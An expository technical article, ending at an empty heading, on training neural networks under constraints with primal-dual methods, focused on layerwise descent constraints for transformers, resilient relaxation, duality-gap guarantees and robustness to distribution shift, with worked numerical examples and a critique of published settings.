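# Constrained training of neural networks with primal-dual methods and robustness to distribution shift

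## Training under constraints, and what distribution shift means

Ordinary training of a neural network aims only for a low average error. Constrained training adds conditions that the finished network must satisfy, such as a cap on its error for one group of people, a limit on its size in memory, or a rule that every layer must reduce the error. Primal-dual methods are a common way to enforce such conditions in large networks. They give each condition a weight and adjust the weights during training. Researchers have begun to ask whether networks trained under constraints are more robust when the data in use differ from the training data.

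### Loss, layers and ordinary training

A neural network is a function made of layers, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In the simplest kind, a layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero (Monga, Li and Eldar, *Algorithm Unrolling*, 2019). The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the last layer gives the prediction.

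The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For a predicted quantity it may be the squared error; for a predicted category it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. What a designer would like to lower is the expected loss, the average over every example the world might supply. Nobody can compute that, so training minimises the average over M collected examples instead:

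(1/M) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example M]

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it imposes no other requirement on the network.

Gradient descent minimises the loss by computing its slope with respect to each parameter and moving the parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)², with a single parameter θ. The slope is 2(θ − 3). With a step size of 0.25 and a start at θ = 0, the next values are 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and each step halves the remaining distance to 3. Training a real network repeats this update for millions or billions of parameters, with slopes estimated from a small batch of examples.

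### When the data change

ERM has good theoretical support when examples in deployment come from the same distribution as the training examples. Distribution shift occurs when the two distributions differ. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), ERM offers no protection against this mismatch. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

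The simplest case is input noise. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes natural disturbances such as a damaged camera sensor, which can blur or pixelate a picture. A noisy photograph of a dog should still be labeled "dog", but the network receives different pixel values. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classifies changes in the inputs as covariate shift and distinguishes them from changes in label frequency and from changes in the relation between input and label.

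A new hospital or a new camera changes many things together. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts of this practical kind and measured how ERM models coped. One task was to detect tumour tissue in small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, which differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan the slides. Accuracy was 93.2% on unseen patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital that the training set lacked. In another task, naming the animal in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the score fell from 47.0 to 31.0 when the cameras were new. (The score, macro F1, counts rare species as heavily as common ones.)

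In the third kind of shift, the proportions of the groups change but the groups themselves stay the same. In the same benchmark, a model that flags toxic comments reached 92.2% accuracy on average, but 56.0% on the combination of label and demographic mention where it did worst. If such comments are a small share of the training set, errors on them barely affect the average loss that ERM minimises, but they lower accuracy much more on a site where those comments are common.

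These gaps may not be due to the shift alone. A new hospital's slides might be harder, so that even a model trained there would do badly. Where the data allowed, Koh and colleagues checked for this by training a second model on a mixture of old and new domains and testing it on the new one. For detecting wheat heads in field photographs, that model scored 63.3, against 49.6 for the model trained without the mixture, so difficulty alone does not explain the drop. However, they chose datasets because the drops were large, and set aside others where a real shift did little harm, including object recognition for driving in new locations. The problem has persisted since 2020. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) finds that recent large pathology models still differ in how well they withstand pixel and stain changes, and that the breadth of their training data matters more than their size.

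Robustness to one shift need not carry over to another. Earlier studies, which Koh and colleagues cite as a reason for building their benchmark, found that models can cope with corrupted images and still fail on images from a different dataset. This is a reason for caution about layerwise constraints, because the experiments on them mostly add artificial disturbances to the inputs. ERM is also hard to beat, even though it has no built-in protection against shift. When Koh and colleagues tried three methods designed for shifted data on their own datasets, the methods generally failed to improve on ERM, except on the toxic-comment task. Two of the three, CORAL and IRM, add a penalty to the average loss.

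### A weight fixed by hand, or a level fixed by hand

A penalty adds a requirement to the loss with a chosen weight, whereas a constraint sets the level the network must reach and leaves the weight to be found. For example, minimising (θ − 3)² without a constraint gives θ = 3. Subject to θ ≤ 1, the best value is θ = 1, where the loss is 4.

The penalty approach minimises (θ − 3)² + cθ for a fixed c, which gives θ = 3 − c/2. With c = 1, θ is 2.5, which breaks the limit θ ≤ 1. With c = 6, θ is 0, which respects the limit but raises the loss to 9. Only c = 4 gives θ = 1, and this weight can't be read off from the limit alone. Multiplying the loss by ten changes the right weight to 40, while the limit is still 1.

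The Lagrangian treats the weight as a second unknown:

L(θ, λ) = (θ − 3)² + λ(θ − 1), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the multiplier. Training minimizes L over θ and maximizes it over λ. Whenever θ exceeds 1, increasing λ makes L grow without limit, so the solution cannot violate the constraint. At the solution, the derivative of L with respect to θ is zero, so 2(θ − 3) + λ = 0. Substituting θ = 1 gives λ = 4.

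Primal-dual training finds the pair by alternating two small steps. The primal step is gradient descent on L with the multiplier held still. The dual step adds the current violation to the multiplier and resets it to zero if it would turn negative. With step sizes of 0.25 and 1:

θ ← θ − 0.25 × [2(θ − 3) + λ]

λ ← max(0, λ + (θ − 1))

The example starts at θ = 3 and λ = 0, where unconstrained training would have finished. The slope is zero, so θ does not change in the first round. It exceeds the limit by 2, so λ rises to 2. In the second round, the slope is 0 + 2 = 2, θ drops by 0.5 to 2.5, and the remaining excess of 1.5 raises λ to 3.5.

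| Round | θ after the primal step | Excess over the limit | λ after the dual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 2.500 | 1.500 | 3.500 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 4.375 |
| 4 | 1.344 | 0.344 | 4.719 |
| 5 | 0.992 | −0.008 | 4.711 |
| 8 | 0.812 | −0.188 | 4.118 |
| 12 | 1.013 | 0.013 | 3.933 |

The multiplier λ overshoots because it has accumulated all the earlier violations, and it pushes θ below 1 for a while. The constraint is then slack, so λ shrinks, and the two spiral in towards θ = 1 and λ = 4.

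The multiplier of 4 measures how fast the best achievable loss would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best loss from 4 to 3.61, a drop of 0.39, or roughly 4 × 0.1. A limit that does not bind, such as θ ≤ 5, has a multiplier of zero. In a network with many constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the largest multipliers mark the constraints where a slight relaxation would reduce the loss most.

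### How much the difference matters in practice

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints in *Position*, and some of their evidence concerns the work of tuning. Training a network with at least half of its weights at zero took seven full runs when they searched over penalty weights, while a constrained method can do it in one. In a second test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights, and none met the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 met it. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalised model that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might well have found a good penalty weight, so the result is about how easy each method is to tune. The constrained method added about 5% to the computing time per run in one setting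 and under 2% in another.

*A Lagrangian Dual Framework for Deep Neural Networks with Constraints* (Fioretto, Mak and colleagues, 2020) includes an engineering comparison in which a neural network's predictions should obey physical laws. On one gas network, the average error in predicted flows was 0.0029% with no constraint term, 0.0592% with a penalty weight fixed at 1, and 0.0007% with learned multipliers. The fixed weight did worse than no penalty, but it was a single untuned value and therefore a weak baseline.

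For some problems, no amount of tuning the penalty weight helps. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. The solution is an interior point, x = arcsin ε. If a penalty c sin x is added instead, the minimum is always at an end of the interval. When c is below 1, it is at π/2, which breaks the constraint. When c is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary. The penalty fails because the curve is not convex, and the losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters either. Plain primal-dual steps also fail on this problem because they do not converge. With damping, an extra term that reduces the multiplier's oscillations, they reach the right answer at every constraint level tested.

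The multiplier method has no automatic guarantee in a neural network, and duality theory is needed to determine whether solving for the multipliers also solves the constrained problem. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that the classical guarantees for penalty methods cover the weighted sum of loss and penalty as a whole, but don't establish whether the requirement behind the penalty holds on new data.

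A penalty suits a mild preference with no natural threshold better than a constraint does. A constraint that holds on the training data can also fail on new data, even from the same distribution. Using multipliers does not by itself make a network robust to distribution shift. If constrained training does make a network robust, it must be because of what the constraints require.

### Layers as steps of an algorithm

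One candidate comes from work that began as a way to save computing time. Sparse coding represents an input X, such as an image patch, as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. The usual algorithm, ISTA, starts from a code of all zeros, then repeatedly multiplies the code by a matrix, adds a transformed copy of X, and shrinks every entry towards zero, setting small ones to zero. Each repetition lowers a loss that combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for using many patterns. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) noticed that each repetition has the same form as a neural network layer. They wrote out a fixed number of repetitions as a network and learned the matrices and shrinking thresholds from data, whereas ISTA computes them from the dictionary. For codes with 100 entries, one step of the learned version was as accurate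 as 18 steps of FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA. For codes with 400 entries, one step was as accurate as 35.

This is called unrolling. Monga and colleagues describe how it spread to many other algorithms in signal and image processing. They report that unrolled networks tend to generalise better than generic ones, and they attribute this to fewer parameters and to the knowledge of the problem built into the design. The original purpose was speed and had little to do with robustness. Gregor and LeCun attributed the speed-up to their network only having to handle inputs from the training distribution. They warned that, although the network copies the form of an iterative algorithm, running it for more steps than it was trained for might not bring it to the true optimum.

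Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, use "unrolled" more loosely. They observe that after ordinary training, unrolled transformers (transformers are the architecture behind today's language models) often fail to lower the loss steadily from layer to layer. They therefore add a constraint that requires each layer to cut the expected loss by a set fraction. The layers must make progress, as optimisation steps do, but the network need not copy any particular algorithm.

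We can expect robustness from this because an algorithm that makes progress from any point can correct a disturbed start. For example, suppose two five-layer networks are meant to move a number from 0 to 3. In the first, every layer halves the distance to 3, so the output is off by about 0.09. In the second, the layers add fixed amounts that sum to 3, so the output is exact. ERM minimizes only the final loss, so it would select the second. If noise moves the start to −1, the first network's error grows to about 0.13, while the second network's output is 2, which is off by 1.

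Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues call this tolerance of perturbations a hallmark of descent algorithms, and expect transformers with descent constraints to share it. The analogy is inexact. The halving network improves from every starting point, whereas a descent constraint requires improvement only on average over the training data. A gradient step can also compute the slope of the loss it is lowering, but a trained classifier's layers have no access to the correct label when the network is in use. They can only apply the correction they learned during training, and a large enough disturbance may take them outside the range where it works.

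## How each layer is made to reduce the loss

Suppose that one can take a prediction from a network after any of its L layers. Let F(l) be the expected loss of the prediction after layer l, and F(0) the loss before any layer has acted. ERM minimises F(L) alone. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues keep this objective and add one descent constraint per layer:

minimise F(L)

subject to F(l) ≤ (1 − α) × F(l − 1), for l = 1, …, L

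The reduction rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a layer that starts from a loss of 0.50 has to bring it down to 0.40 or lower. The theory allows a different rate for each layer, but the experiments use the same rate throughout. Nothing here depends on the network being a transformer, and a designer could write the same constraints for other deep networks. (Related work on networks that solve optimisation problems constrains the size of a gradient instead of the loss.)

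Because the constraints apply only to averages, a layer may make some predictions worse. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues measured how often this happens in RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model they trained with α = 0.2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. On test reviews, the loss fell in 70.8% of the steps from one layer to the next. The median ratio of a layer's loss to the previous layer's was 0.82, close to the required 0.8, and the mean was 0.87.

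### Reading a loss off every layer

A transformer layer takes in a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of text or patch of an image, and returns a sequence of the same shape. The module that converts the last layer's output into a prediction can therefore also take the output of any earlier layer as input.

For text, this module (the readout) is a linear map followed by a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues share one readout across all layers. In DistilBERT, a smaller language model, it acts on the vector at a special position that represents the whole text. In the unrolled transformer (UT), an architecture whose layers imitate descent steps, it acts on the average of all the vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. Video denoising with a standard vision transformer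 needs no readout, because each layer's output is already a cleaned-up frame, which the loss compares with the original.

Sharing the readout makes the constraint stricter, because the output after layer 5, for example, must already be in the form that the final prediction uses. If each layer had its own readout, an early layer could achieve a low loss as long as its output contained the relevant information in some form.

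### The weight on each layer's loss

With a multiplier λ(l) for the constraint on layer l, the Lagrangian is

F(L) + sum over l of λ(l) × [F(l) − (1 − α)F(l − 1)]

Every intermediate loss appears in this sum twice. F(3), for example, appears with a plus sign in the constraint on layer 3, which limits it, and with a minus sign in the constraint on layer 4, where it sets the limit. Collecting terms gives the total weight on each loss:

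| Loss | Weight in the Lagrangian |
|---|---|
| F(L), after the last layer | 1 + λ(L) |
| F(l), after an intermediate layer | λ(l) − (1 − α)λ(l + 1) |
| F(0), before the first layer | −(1 − α)λ(1) |

While the multipliers are fixed, constrained training is gradient descent on a weighted sum of layer losses. If the multipliers are all zero, only F(L) remains, and training is ERM. Designers can also attach losses to intermediate layers with fixed weights chosen by hand. Testing whether the descent requirement itself makes a network robust, or whether any loss on the intermediate layers would have the same effect, requires comparing constrained training with both ERM and training on such a fixed-weight sum.

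These weights can turn negative, whereas weights chosen by hand would normally be positive. If layer 3 more than meets its constraint, λ(3) shrinks to zero. If layer 4 violates its constraint at the same time, the weight on F(3) is −(1 − α)λ(4), and gradient descent raises the loss after layer 3. This happens because layer 4's constraint limits the ratio F(4)/F(3), and raising F(3) lowers that ratio just as reducing F(4) does.

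### The reference loss

A network can therefore satisfy every descent constraint without making better predictions. For example, with five layers, α = 0.2 and a final loss of 0.30, the constraints hold if the losses from F(0) onward are about 0.92, 0.73, 0.59, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.30. If the loss was initially 0.60 at every stage before the last, training could reach this sequence mostly by making the early predictions worse, while the final loss stayed at 0.30.

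F(0) is the weak point, since its weight is never positive and no constraint limits it from above. To prevent this trivial solution, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues add a constraint with a fixed reference loss f0:

F(1) ≤ (1 − α) × f0

Raising F(0) has no effect on this limit. With f0 = 0.70 in the example, the first layer's loss can be at most 0.56, and the limits for the next four layers are at most 0.45, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.23. The final loss of 0.30 is now above its limit, so the network has to improve its output.

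The reference loss limits how far the early losses can rise, but it doesn't remove the negative weights. If a layer's loss is below its limit, it can still rise towards that limit, and a large f0 leaves more room for this. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues observe that some constrained networks start from a higher loss than their unconstrained counterparts because of the choice of f0. Fixed limits of (1 − α)^l × f0 for each layer l would give only positive weights, but they would also let the loss rise from one layer to the next wherever both layers stayed under their limits.

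They also encountered a trivial solution that f0 did not prevent. The original version of DUST, an unrolled transformer for video, learns two numbers that balance the terms of its layers. Under the descent constraints, training could satisfy the constraints by setting the weight of one term to zero, so they fixed the numbers at 0.9 and 0.25. In preliminary runs, fixing them appeared to make little difference to unconstrained networks.

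### The training algorithm

All multipliers start at zero. Each batch of M examples then goes through the same steps:

1. Run the batch through the network and keep the output of every layer.
2. Compute the average loss after each layer, and combine these losses into the Lagrangian with the current multipliers.
3. Take the primal step on the network's parameters T: T ← T − η₁ × (gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to T).
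4. Take the dual step for each layer: λ(l) ← max(0, λ(l) + η₂ × [F(l) − (1 − α)F(l − 1)]).

After the last pass through the data, the algorithm returns the parameters T. The multipliers are not used at inference, so a constrained model takes no more computation to run than an unconstrained one.

If a three-layer network with α = 0.2 and f0 = 0.75 has losses of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.30 on a batch, the limits are 0.60 for layer 1 (from f0), 0.40 for layer 2 and 0.44 for layer 3. Only layer 2 violates its limit, by 0.15. With a dual step size of 1, the multipliers become 0, 0.15 and 0, and the weights on the three losses are −0.12, 0.15 and 1. The next primal step therefore mainly lowers the final loss, but it also lowers the loss after layer 2 and raises the loss after layer 1. If the layer 1 loss rises above 0.60, λ(1) starts to grow, which counteracts the increase.

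The two step sizes can differ greatly. In their text experiments, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues fixed η₁ at 0.00001 and tuned η₂, which ranged from 0.015 to 0.092 in the best runs they list. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of each violation, but the multiplier sums these estimates over many batches, so much of the noise cancels.

The multipliers take up almost no memory, since Llama's 32 layers need only 32 extra numbers. An ordinary forward pass already computes every layer's output, and training normally stores these outputs to compute the slopes. One backward pass then computes the slopes for the whole weighted sum. The extra computation comes from the readouts, but each one is tiny for a film review with two possible labels.

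The extra computation is much larger for Llama. The model represents each token by 4,096 numbers and chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so one readout takes roughly 525 million multiplications per token. Thirty-one extra readouts take about 16 billion, twice as many as an ordinary forward pass through the whole model. Memory could be a bigger problem, because the scores for 32 readouts amount to about four million numbers per token unless the program handles the layers one at a time. These counts are rough, and a program could save work by reading out only some of the tokens, but the computation and memory the method needs depend heavily on the number of classes.

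### What the published settings require

Chaining the constraints from f0 to the last layer gives a ceiling on the final loss:

F(L) ≤ (1 − α)^L × f0

The ceiling falls quickly with depth. Even a reduction rate of 0.2 lowers it to less than 0.5% of the reference loss over RoBERTa's 24 layers.

For Llama, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues list α = 0.95, f0 = 12 and 32 layers. Taken literally, each layer would have to remove 95% of the remaining loss, and the ceiling on the last layer's loss would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, which no language model could approach. If 0.95 is instead the retained factor 1 − α, each layer removes 5%, and the ceiling is 12 × 0.95³², or about 2.3. This second reading also agrees with their plot of Llama's layer losses, whose scale runs from 2 to 12. An f0 of 12 makes sense because uniform guessing among 128,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.8.

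The same reading is the only plausible one for their text classifiers:

| Model and task | Listed α | f0 | Layers | Ceiling if the listed α is the share retained | Ceiling if it is the share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 0.95 | 12 | 32 | 2.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 0.774 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.046 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| UT, film reviews | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.0009 |

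Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues' test of different reduction rates suggests the same thing. The listed settings run from 1.0 down to 0.5, but the discussion of the results and the plot on their conference poster both use rates from 0.0 to 0.5. The settings seem to list 1 − α as α, at least for text. The depth given for DistilBERT is also doubtful, because their plot of its error by layer covers only six layers. With six layers, the ceiling would be 0.21, which is much easier to reach than 0.046.

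The α values listed for the video experiments, 6.50 for DUST and 5.50 for UT, are harder to explain. As reduction rates, they would require negative losses, and as retained factors, they would let the loss grow more than fivefold at every layer. A misplaced decimal point would explain them, but that is a guess. The vision transformer's value, 0.44, is possible under either reading. Anyone repeating the video experiments would have to search for these values again, whatever the dataset or noise level, because a single search per architecture supplied the settings for all of them.

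Under the likelier reading, the Llama constraints are mild at the end and more demanding in the middle. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 10% for the correct token. But the loss has to fall to 5.3 by layer 16, and lower still if the early layers did better than their limits. Ordinary training may reduce the loss mostly in later layers, as in the unconstrained RoBERTa, where the loss stays high until the last few layers and spikes at layer 19. If so, the constraints would mainly make the loss fall in earlier layers.

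No application requires a specific loss reduction per layer, such as 5%, so the designer has to find α and f0 by trial, much like a penalty weight.

### When the constraints are too strict

It's easy to choose constraints that no network can satisfy. For UT on a task with three labels (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither), the listed settings cap the loss at 0.81 after the first layer and 0.66 after the third. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 1.10, and this model classified fewer than half of the test pairs correctly, so it probably never came near the caps. With the plain dual step, the multiplier on an impossible constraint keeps growing throughout training.

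Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, deal with this by letting training loosen the constraints, with a penalty for doing so. Designers often don't know how strict the constraints should be. For example, an image classifier should tolerate rotated pictures, but how much tolerance is useful depends on the data and the model. The method relaxes each constraint until the penalty for relaxing it a little further equals the resulting improvement in the main objective. Constraints that are easy to meet barely change, while difficult ones receive more slack. The paper proves that such a balance exists if the best achievable objective is a convex function of the slack, and that it is unique if the penalty is strictly convex.

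Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues apply this to the descent constraints. Layer l may exceed its limit by a slack u(l) ≥ 0, and the objective grows by (β/2) × u(l)². The part of the Lagrangian that contains the slack is

(β/2) × u(l)² − λ(l) × u(l)

Its derivative with respect to u(l) is βu(l) − λ(l), which is zero when u(l) = λ(l)/β. So the slack is proportional to the multiplier, and a larger β makes the slack smaller.

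Write v(l) for the violation F(l) − (1 − α)F(l − 1). With slack, the dual step adds only the part of the violation that exceeds u(l). Substituting λ(l)/β for the slack gives

λ(l) ← max(0, λ(l) + η₂ × [v(l) − λ(l)/β])

which is the same as

λ(l) ← max(0, (1 − η₂/β) × λ(l) + η₂ × v(l))

The multiplier loses a small share of its value at every step and stops growing once it reaches β times the violation. In the Llama run, with η₂ = 0.1 and β = 1.5, each step multiplies the old value by 0.933, so a violation loses half its influence in about 10 batches. For DUST, with η₂ = 0.000278 and β = 0.75, this halving takes about 1,900 batches.

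Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues give the decay factor as 1 − 1/β. At β = 1 this is zero, so the multiplier would depend only on the current batch. At the values of β listed for video, between 0.71 and 0.78, the factor would be negative. The formula most likely omits the step size η₂ by mistake. Common training software multiplies a weight-decay setting by the step size, so a setting of 1/β would produce the correct factor.

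One of their tests supports this explanation. With β = 1, they varied η₂ from 0.001 to 0.1 and accuracy changed little. One would expect this under the derived rule, because the multiplier settles at β times the violation whatever the step size. Under the printed rule, the multiplier would be η₂ times the current violation, so it would vary a hundredfold.

The relaxation also brings back something that constraints were meant to avoid. The cheapest slack that permits a violation v(l) is v(l) itself, so the relaxed problem amounts to minimising

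F(L) + (β/2) × sum over l of max(0, v(l))²

This is a penalty method whose weight, β, is chosen by hand. In the earlier one-parameter problem, minimising (θ − 3)² subject to θ ≤ 1, a β of 4 gives θ = 1.67 and a multiplier of 2.67, while a β of 40 gives θ = 1.10 and a multiplier of 3.81. The values approach the exact solution, θ = 1 with a multiplier of 4, only as β grows without limit. Hounie and colleagues stress that their method differs from adding each requirement to the objective with a fixed weight, and they're right, because the multiplier here grows with the violation and falls to zero once the constraint holds. Still, any constraint that keeps a positive multiplier ends up violated by λ(l)/β.

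Small violations add up over many layers. If each of Llama's 32 layers exceeded its limit by 0.1, the upper bound on the final loss would rise from 2.3 to about 3.9.

### Warm-up and restarts

In their video experiments, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues first train for one pass through the data without constraints, because they found that this made constrained training more stable. It probably helps because a network at the start of training violates its constraints badly, and the multipliers would grow in response to violations that ordinary training soon removes.

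They also reset all slacks to zero after every pass through the data. The slacks tended to start high and shrink slowly, and the resets led to tighter solutions sooner. This suggests that the program stores the slacks as separate variables, since a slack that always equalled λ(l)/β would leave nothing to reset. The algorithm of Hounie and colleagues works in this way, with one step for the slack and another for the multiplier:

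u(l) ← max(0, u(l) − ηᵤ × [βu(l) − λ(l)])

λ(l) ← max(0, λ(l) + η₂ × [v(l) − u(l)])

After a reset, the whole violation counts towards the multiplier until the slack grows back. This pushes the network towards the original limits more strongly than the relaxed problem alone would, so β no longer fully determines how strict the training is.

Even with these measures, some video runs never reached a feasible solution and ended with very large errors. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues recommend choosing the dual step's settings carefully and checking at the end of training that the constraints hold.

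## Why the dual problem can stand in for the constrained one

Primal-dual training approaches the constrained problem through its dual, which is to find the multipliers that make the minimum of the Lagrangian as large as possible. The best dual value can't exceed the best value of the constrained problem, because when a network satisfies the constraints, the Lagrangian adds only zero or negative terms to its loss. The difference between the two values is the duality gap. If the gap is large, even a perfect search over the multipliers can lead to a network that doesn't solve the constrained problem.

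The earlier problem of minimising cos x subject to a limit on sin x, for x between 0 and π/2, has a large duality gap. With a limit of 0.6, the best feasible x is about 0.64, where the cosine is 0.8. The Lagrangian, cos x + λ(sin x − 0.6), is again lowest at an end of the interval. It equals 1 − 0.6λ at x = 0 and 0.4λ at x = π/2. The dual function is the smaller of these two values. It is largest at λ = 1, where both are 0.4, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. As with a fixed penalty, neither minimiser solves the constrained problem.

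Although neural network training is nonconvex, Chamon and Ribeiro proved that the duality gap is small for rich enough networks if the losses are convex in the prediction. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extended the proof to losses that are not convex in the prediction. Both proofs begin with an easier problem, in which the model can be any function from a very large class.

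### Why the problem over functions has no gap

Suppose x can depend on an input distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the limit applies to the average sine. Then x can be π/2 on 60% of the inputs and 0 on the other 40%. The average sine is 0.6, which meets the limit. The average cosine is 0.4, which equals the dual value, so the gap disappears even though the cosine is still not convex.

The general proof uses the same switching. For any two functions and any share, say 30%, Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees a set of inputs that accounts for exactly 30% of the first function's expected loss, for every loss in the problem, while the remaining inputs account for exactly 70% of the second function's. Using the first function on this set and the second elsewhere gives the 30/70 weighted average of their expected losses. The achievable combinations of objective and constraint values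 therefore form a convex set. A flat surface touches this set at the best feasible point, and its slopes give multipliers for which the duality gap is zero.

The argument is simpler when the loss is convex in the network's predictions, meaning that the loss of the average of two predictions is no higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) are convex in this sense, though not in the network's parameters. But a descent constraint limits F(l) − (1 − α)F(l − 1), and the difference of two convex losses is not convex in general. Layerwise training therefore needs the later proof and its extra conditions.

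### From functions to networks and samples

In practice, training searches over networks with a fixed architecture. Chamon and colleagues compare this set of networks with its closed convex hull, which contains all weighted averages of the networks' outputs and the limits of such averages. Suppose every function in the hull is within distance ν of some network, on average over the inputs. If the loss changes by at most C per unit change in the prediction, replacing the best function in the hull with such a network changes each expected loss by at most Cν. The proof first tightens every constraint by Cν so that the network still satisfies the original constraints. The multipliers appear in the bound because they measure how much this tightening raises the optimal objective value.

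Training also replaces expected losses with averages over M samples. Let ζ bound the resulting error for every network in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The order of the steps matters because sampling first would require small errors for every function in the hull, which is generally too large a class for that.

Write P for the best value of the constrained problem over networks, and D for the best value of the dual problem computed from samples. The result is

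|P − D| ≤ (1 + Δ) × (Cν + ζ)

| Symbol | Meaning | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The largest sum of optimal multipliers among the dual problems in the proof | Looser constraints |
| C | How fast the loss can change with the prediction | A smoother loss |
| ν | Distance from the convex hull to the nearest network | A richer network |
| ζ | Sampling error | More data or a simpler network |

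At least one network that minimises the sampled Lagrangian at the best multipliers exceeds each limit by no more than ζ. For example, with Δ = 3, Cν = 0.01 and ζ = 0.02, the objective value could be off by as much as 0.12, but this network would exceed each limit by at most 0.02.

For large networks, the bound is only qualitative. One formula for ζ uses the VC dimension, which is roughly the largest number of examples on which a model class can produce every pattern of high and low losses. If the loss lies between 0 and B, the formula gives a ζ of about 0.12B for a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million samples. For a VC dimension of a million and 100 million samples, it gives about 0.44B, almost half the range of the loss.

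Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues apply the theorem to descent constraints, one for each layer. They reason that if each constraint holds with probability 1 − δ, all L hold with probability (1 − δ)^L, which is 29% for 24 layers and δ = 0.05. Because this probability falls with depth, they add a separate proof of convergence across layers. The problem looks minor, because the original theorem covers all m constraints together with probability 1 − (3m + 2)δ, and ζ depends on δ only logarithmically. Dividing δ = 0.05 by 74 gives 95% confidence for all 24 layers and barely changes ζ.

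### Where the assumptions can fail

For layerwise constraints, several of the theorem's assumptions are harder to meet than Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest. They describe the assumptions as readily satisfied in practice.

The argument assumes that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate, but cross-entropy does neither. Lowering the correct answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes the prediction but adds 4.6 to the loss. Without a limit on this rate, a small ν doesn't guarantee a small change in the loss. The lack of an upper bound is a bigger problem with descent constraints, because the weight on an intermediate loss can be negative. If training could raise that loss without limit while later layers still recovered, the Lagrangian would have no minimum. A floor of 0.001 on the probabilities caps the loss at 6.9, but C, the limit on the rate, can then be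 as large as 1,000.

**Networks close to their convex hull.** If ν is large, the best network's objective value may be much worse than the dual value. Proofs that neural networks can approximate any continuous function let the network grow until the error is small enough. But descent constraints also apply to the output after layer 1, and a single layer of fixed width approximates poorly. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues assume a good approximation at every depth, but their wording allows a different network for each depth. The constraints link the layers of one network, so the proof requires a single network that approximates well at all depths.

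For nonconvex losses, the hull must also be decomposable, meaning that if it contains two functions, it also contains every function that switches between them on some set of inputs. Without this condition, a gap can remain even when ν is zero. In the cosine problem, if the model has to give the same x for every input, the class is its own convex hull and ν is zero, but the gap is still 0.4. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues do not list this condition, although it is required for descent constraints. It is also doubtful for a fixed network with bounded weights, because such networks, and averages of them, can't jump from one value to another.

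The data must be **nonatomic**, meaning that no single input has positive probability. This condition is needed because a function can't split one input between two outputs. In the cosine problem with two equally likely inputs, the best average cosine is 0.49, which leaves a gap of 0.09. With k equally likely inputs, the gap is at most about 0.41/k. Text is always atomic, because there are finitely many texts of a given length, but there are so many that the gap is probably small. Adding continuous noise to the inputs during training, as Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues do for RoBERTa, removes the atoms.

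Strict feasibility requires that some network satisfy every constraint by a margin of at least Cν + ξ, for some positive ξ. Otherwise the multipliers can grow without limit. Chamon and colleagues show that, given this margin, Δ is at most B/ξ.

Chamon and colleagues motivate the dual problem with an example that has no margin. Both of its candidate models satisfy the true constraints, but the better one satisfies them exactly, so sampling noise almost always makes it violate one of the sampled constraints. Minimising the sampled loss under the sampled constraints therefore selects the worse model, whose loss is 1/8 instead of 1/16, however large the sample. The example contradicts an earlier theorem of Chamon and Ribeiro that this direct approach works whenever ordinary learning does. Chamon and colleagues' own theorem doesn't cover the example either, because neither model has any room to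 spare.

In deep networks the margin has to be very small. The final loss can't be negative, so Cν + ξ can't exceed the ceiling on that loss, which is only 0.0047 × f0 for RoBERTa's 24 layers. If the loss can reach f0, the guarantee on Δ is no better than about 210, and a combined approximation and sampling error of 0.01 could become about 2 in the bound. The actual multipliers may be far smaller. Resilient relaxation, which Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest for restoring feasibility, creates a margin by changing the problem.

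### Which network the dual problem returns

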